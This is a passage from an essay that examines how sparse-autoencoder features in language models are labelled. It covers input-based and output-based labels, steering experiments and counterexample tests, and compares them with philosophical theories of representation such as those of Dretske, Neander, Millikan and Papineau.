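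Ma and colleagues then found the words that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning. They put three words at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced other words with them. They also tried short phrases, and words together with what usually came before them. A feature that tracked reasoning should have changed little, but in each setting between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active.

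For the features that didn't respond to the insertions, they used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write counterexamples. Gemini first guessed what pattern the feature was detecting, then wrote two kinds of text:

- text without reasoning that contained the pattern, which counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest activity on the reasoning texts;
- paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted if its activity stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

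It had up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three successful examples of each kind. Gemini then judged whether the feature followed reasoning. The table adds up the results across the 14 main settings, so a feature that was a candidate in two of them counts twice.

| Result | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,400 |
| Large increase after inserting words (d of at least 0.8) | 614 |
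| Medium or small increase (d from 0.2 to 0.8) | 422 |
| No clear increase | 364 |
| Tested with counterexamples, out of those 364 | 248 |
| Judged to follow reasoning, out of those 248 | 0 |

Many of the 248 features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". They were active when these phrases appeared in text without reasoning, and inactive when a paraphrase kept the reasoning but removed the phrases.

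The first stage is less conclusive than the headline range suggests, because the range includes small increases and each feature's result was the largest effect from several ways of inserting words. Still, 44% of the candidates showed a large effect, and the paraphrases provide separate evidence for the others that Gemini tested.

### Why an autoencoder might prefer words

Ma and colleagues suggest that the penalty for using features favours simple cues. In their simplified model, the activity for a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies in the same direction. The other is the rest of the reasoning, which varies between texts and is spread over many directions. The penalty reduces each part by a fixed amount, λ/2, and removes it if it is smaller than that:

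size kept = max(0, original size − λ/2).

Suppose λ/2 is 1 and the cue has size 3. The rest of the reasoning also has a total size of about 3, but it is spread over 100 directions at right angles to each other, with a typical size of 0.3 in each. The autoencoder shrinks the cue from 3 to 2 and removes nearly all of the 100 smaller parts. Only the cue gets a regularly active feature, even though the rest of the reasoning was about as large in the model's activity.

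Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this model leaves out much of how autoencoders learn. But it suggests why the best single feature for separating reasoning from other text might track vocabulary, even if the language model represents more than vocabulary. They also say their results don't rule out features that combine words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

### Is a counterexample an error?

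A counterexample doesn't by itself show that the feature isn't about reasoning. The person at the gate can mistake a cardboard cow for a real one, and she might fail to recognise a real cow from an odd angle. Someone given ten tries to fool her would probably succeed, but her thought would still be about cows.

The *pattern* of failures is better evidence. Dretske and Schulte both treat a state's staying the same while sensory input varies as evidence for a distal object. A feature that stops responding when a paraphrase removes certain phrases lacks this constancy. Neander's test also favours the words over the reasoning, as it favoured shape over food for the toad, because the feature responds to the words without the reasoning but not to the reasoning without the words.

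A theory based on use could give a different answer, because it allows a representation to be wrong most of the time, as the vervet monkeys' eagle call is. If later layers used a feature for something that succeeded only when a text contained reasoning, the feature might be about reasoning despite its many mistakes. Ma and colleagues' results neither show this nor rule it out. In their small steering experiment on one model, raising one of the features lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 26.7% to 20.0%, raising another lowered it to 10.0%, and raising a third left it unchanged. They don't treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning, because making a model say "wait" more often might change its answers anyway.

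### Labels based on effects

A label based on the texts that activate a feature may not describe what the feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Raising its activity makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

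They compared labels based on inputs with two kinds of label based on outputs. For the first kind, they multiplied the feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to choose its next token, which gave a list of the tokens the feature promotes. For the second, they raised the feature's activity and recorded which tokens became more likely. In both cases, a language model turned the list of tokens into a label.

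They tested each label in two ways.

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature was more active on average in the first five.
- For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A language model then had to pick the texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

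Across four language models, input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined the two usually did best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels passed the tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. In another 23% they described different but complementary aspects of the feature, as with the trade war feature, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

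The input test would probably not have caught the mistake about reasoning. If a language model writes five sentences with reasoning and five without, the first five are more likely to contain words like "therefore". A feature that responds only to those words would then pass the test under the label "reasoning".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find both kinds of label without running the model on any text. They describe the pattern that activates a feature, e_i, as what the feature reads, and its direction, d_i, as what it writes. Roughly, for each token t they calculate

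input score = e_i · (the model's vector for t as an input)

output score = d_i · (the model's weights for t as an output).

Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear word meaning if a few tokens dominate its scores and the ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents them. About a quarter of the features in two versions of Gemma 2 qualify based on their output scores, though the proportion depends on the choice of cut-offs. In a Llama model, the input scores give clear meanings mostly in the early layers, and the output scores mostly in the later ones.

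To check the output scores, Liu and Deng switched off features with a clear word meaning and measured the effect on the token that each one favoured most. They compared this with the effect of switching off another feature of matched size that was active at the same point. The first feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This supports the claim that these features influence the predicted words, but it doesn't test the input scores.

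### An effect can depend on how hard one pushes

Labels based on effects also depend on the choice of experiment. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers often steer one feature at one strength and miss what happens at other settings. They varied the strength, steered several features together, and compared the results with those from steering along random directions.

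One feature of a small Qwen model was most active where the model said it was an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. When steering increased the feature's activity, the disclaimers disappeared entirely at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model often talked like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in a Gemma model gave a cleaner result, in which statements about what "we" do replaced the disclaimers. The label "AI disclaimer" therefore describes the feature's effect over only part of the range of steering strengths.

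Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three of the Qwen model's features, whose labels concerned philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe when they suppressed any one of them. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their sentence structure but had placeholders where the content should have been. A strict check found this in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they changed the model's activity by a similar amount in random directions. An experiment on a single feature can miss what that feature does together with others, because the others make up for its absence.

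### Starting from the word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) also assigns labels by what the model would say, but it starts with a token and finds the direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later in the text. The method, called the Jacobian lens, averages this effect over a thousand prompts so that the direction doesn't depend on any one context. A Jacobian is a table of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

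In one experiment, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The researchers also measured the model's activity when asked to talk about a concept, and split the result into two parts. The part that could be built from a few of these word directions accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

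These tests are good measures of what the model is disposed to output, but a model can use information without being disposed to output a word for it. When Claude had to predict the next word of a story in the past tense, its prediction fitted the tense, although "past" wasn't among the leading words from the lens. "Past" did appear there when Claude had to state when the events took place. An output-based label can therefore miss information that the model is using. A disposition to output "soccer" also doesn't show whether a direction represents the sport or the word.

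### Producers, consumers and the two kinds of label

The contrast between input-based and output-based labels resembles the one between Neander's theory, which starts from what a system responds to, and the consumer-based theories of Millikan and Papineau. Landau and Keren draw part of this connection when they say that Shea's emphasis on consumers makes it essential to study the mechanisms inside language models.

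This only partly matches Neander's account, because an input-based label describes what activates a feature now, while Neander asks which responses explain why selection kept the system. If "therefore" and reasoning usually occurred together in the training data, the feature might respond to the word, but we would still need to know which response training rewarded. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics requires a history of selection, which neither scores nor steering measures.

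An output-based label isn't quite what Millikan or Papineau is looking for either. Steering the trade war feature shows that it leads the model to produce words about war. For Papineau, the feature's content would be the condition that must hold for producing those words to succeed, perhaps that the text is about to mention a trade war. Steering doesn't show what that condition is, just as watching which way a bacterium swims doesn't show that it needs oxygen-poor water.

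| | What it identifies in the trade war feature | What a theory of content would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Input-based label | Activity in sentences about business competition | Which response explains why training kept the feature |
| Output-based label | More words about war | What must be true for those words to be the right ones |

### What these tests can decide

Tests like these can separate two candidates if researchers can change one without the other. Reasoning and the words typical of it normally occur together, but people or language models can write texts that have only one of them. If such a text activates the feature, that is evidence that the feature responds to the one present. Steering features or switching them off can also distinguish those that affect the output from those that are only correlated with it.

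Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why some candidates remain. They classify scores for automatic labels as evidence of association, which shows only that things occur together. Interventions provide stronger evidence because they show what changes when something else is changed. But even interventions leave open every hypothesis that predicts the same results. If a text's sentiment and topic always change together, for example, no method can identify either separately. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet.

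Some candidates for what a feature represents always occur together. Each token in a language model's vocabulary has a fixed number, so no prompt could contain the token for "wait" without that number. Tests that vary the prompt therefore can't show whether a feature represents the token or its number. Quine raised the same problem about whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, since one is never present without the other.

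Being able to separate all the links in the chain would not solve the stopping problem, because a test of what a feature follows would then pick out the nearest link. The bridge feature would follow the texts and images rather than the bridge. Researchers can also alter an earlier layer's activity without changing the prompt, and a feature that depends on that layer would then follow the altered activity rather than the text. Likewise, the thought of the person at the gate follows her retinal image when there is an image but no cow. If a state's content were whatever it followed in such a test, her thought would be about the image, and nobody could think about cows.

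The paraphrase test is more useful because it checks whether the feature activates when the same reasoning is expressed in different words. But theories like Dretske's and Schulte's, not the test, give the reason to count this flexibility as evidence of distal content. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly warn that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from finding a piece of information in a network.

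Researchers could know every text that activates the trade war feature and every effect it has on the output, and still disagree about whether it represents business rivalry or the likelihood that the next word will be "war". More measurements of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because both sides would already accept the results.
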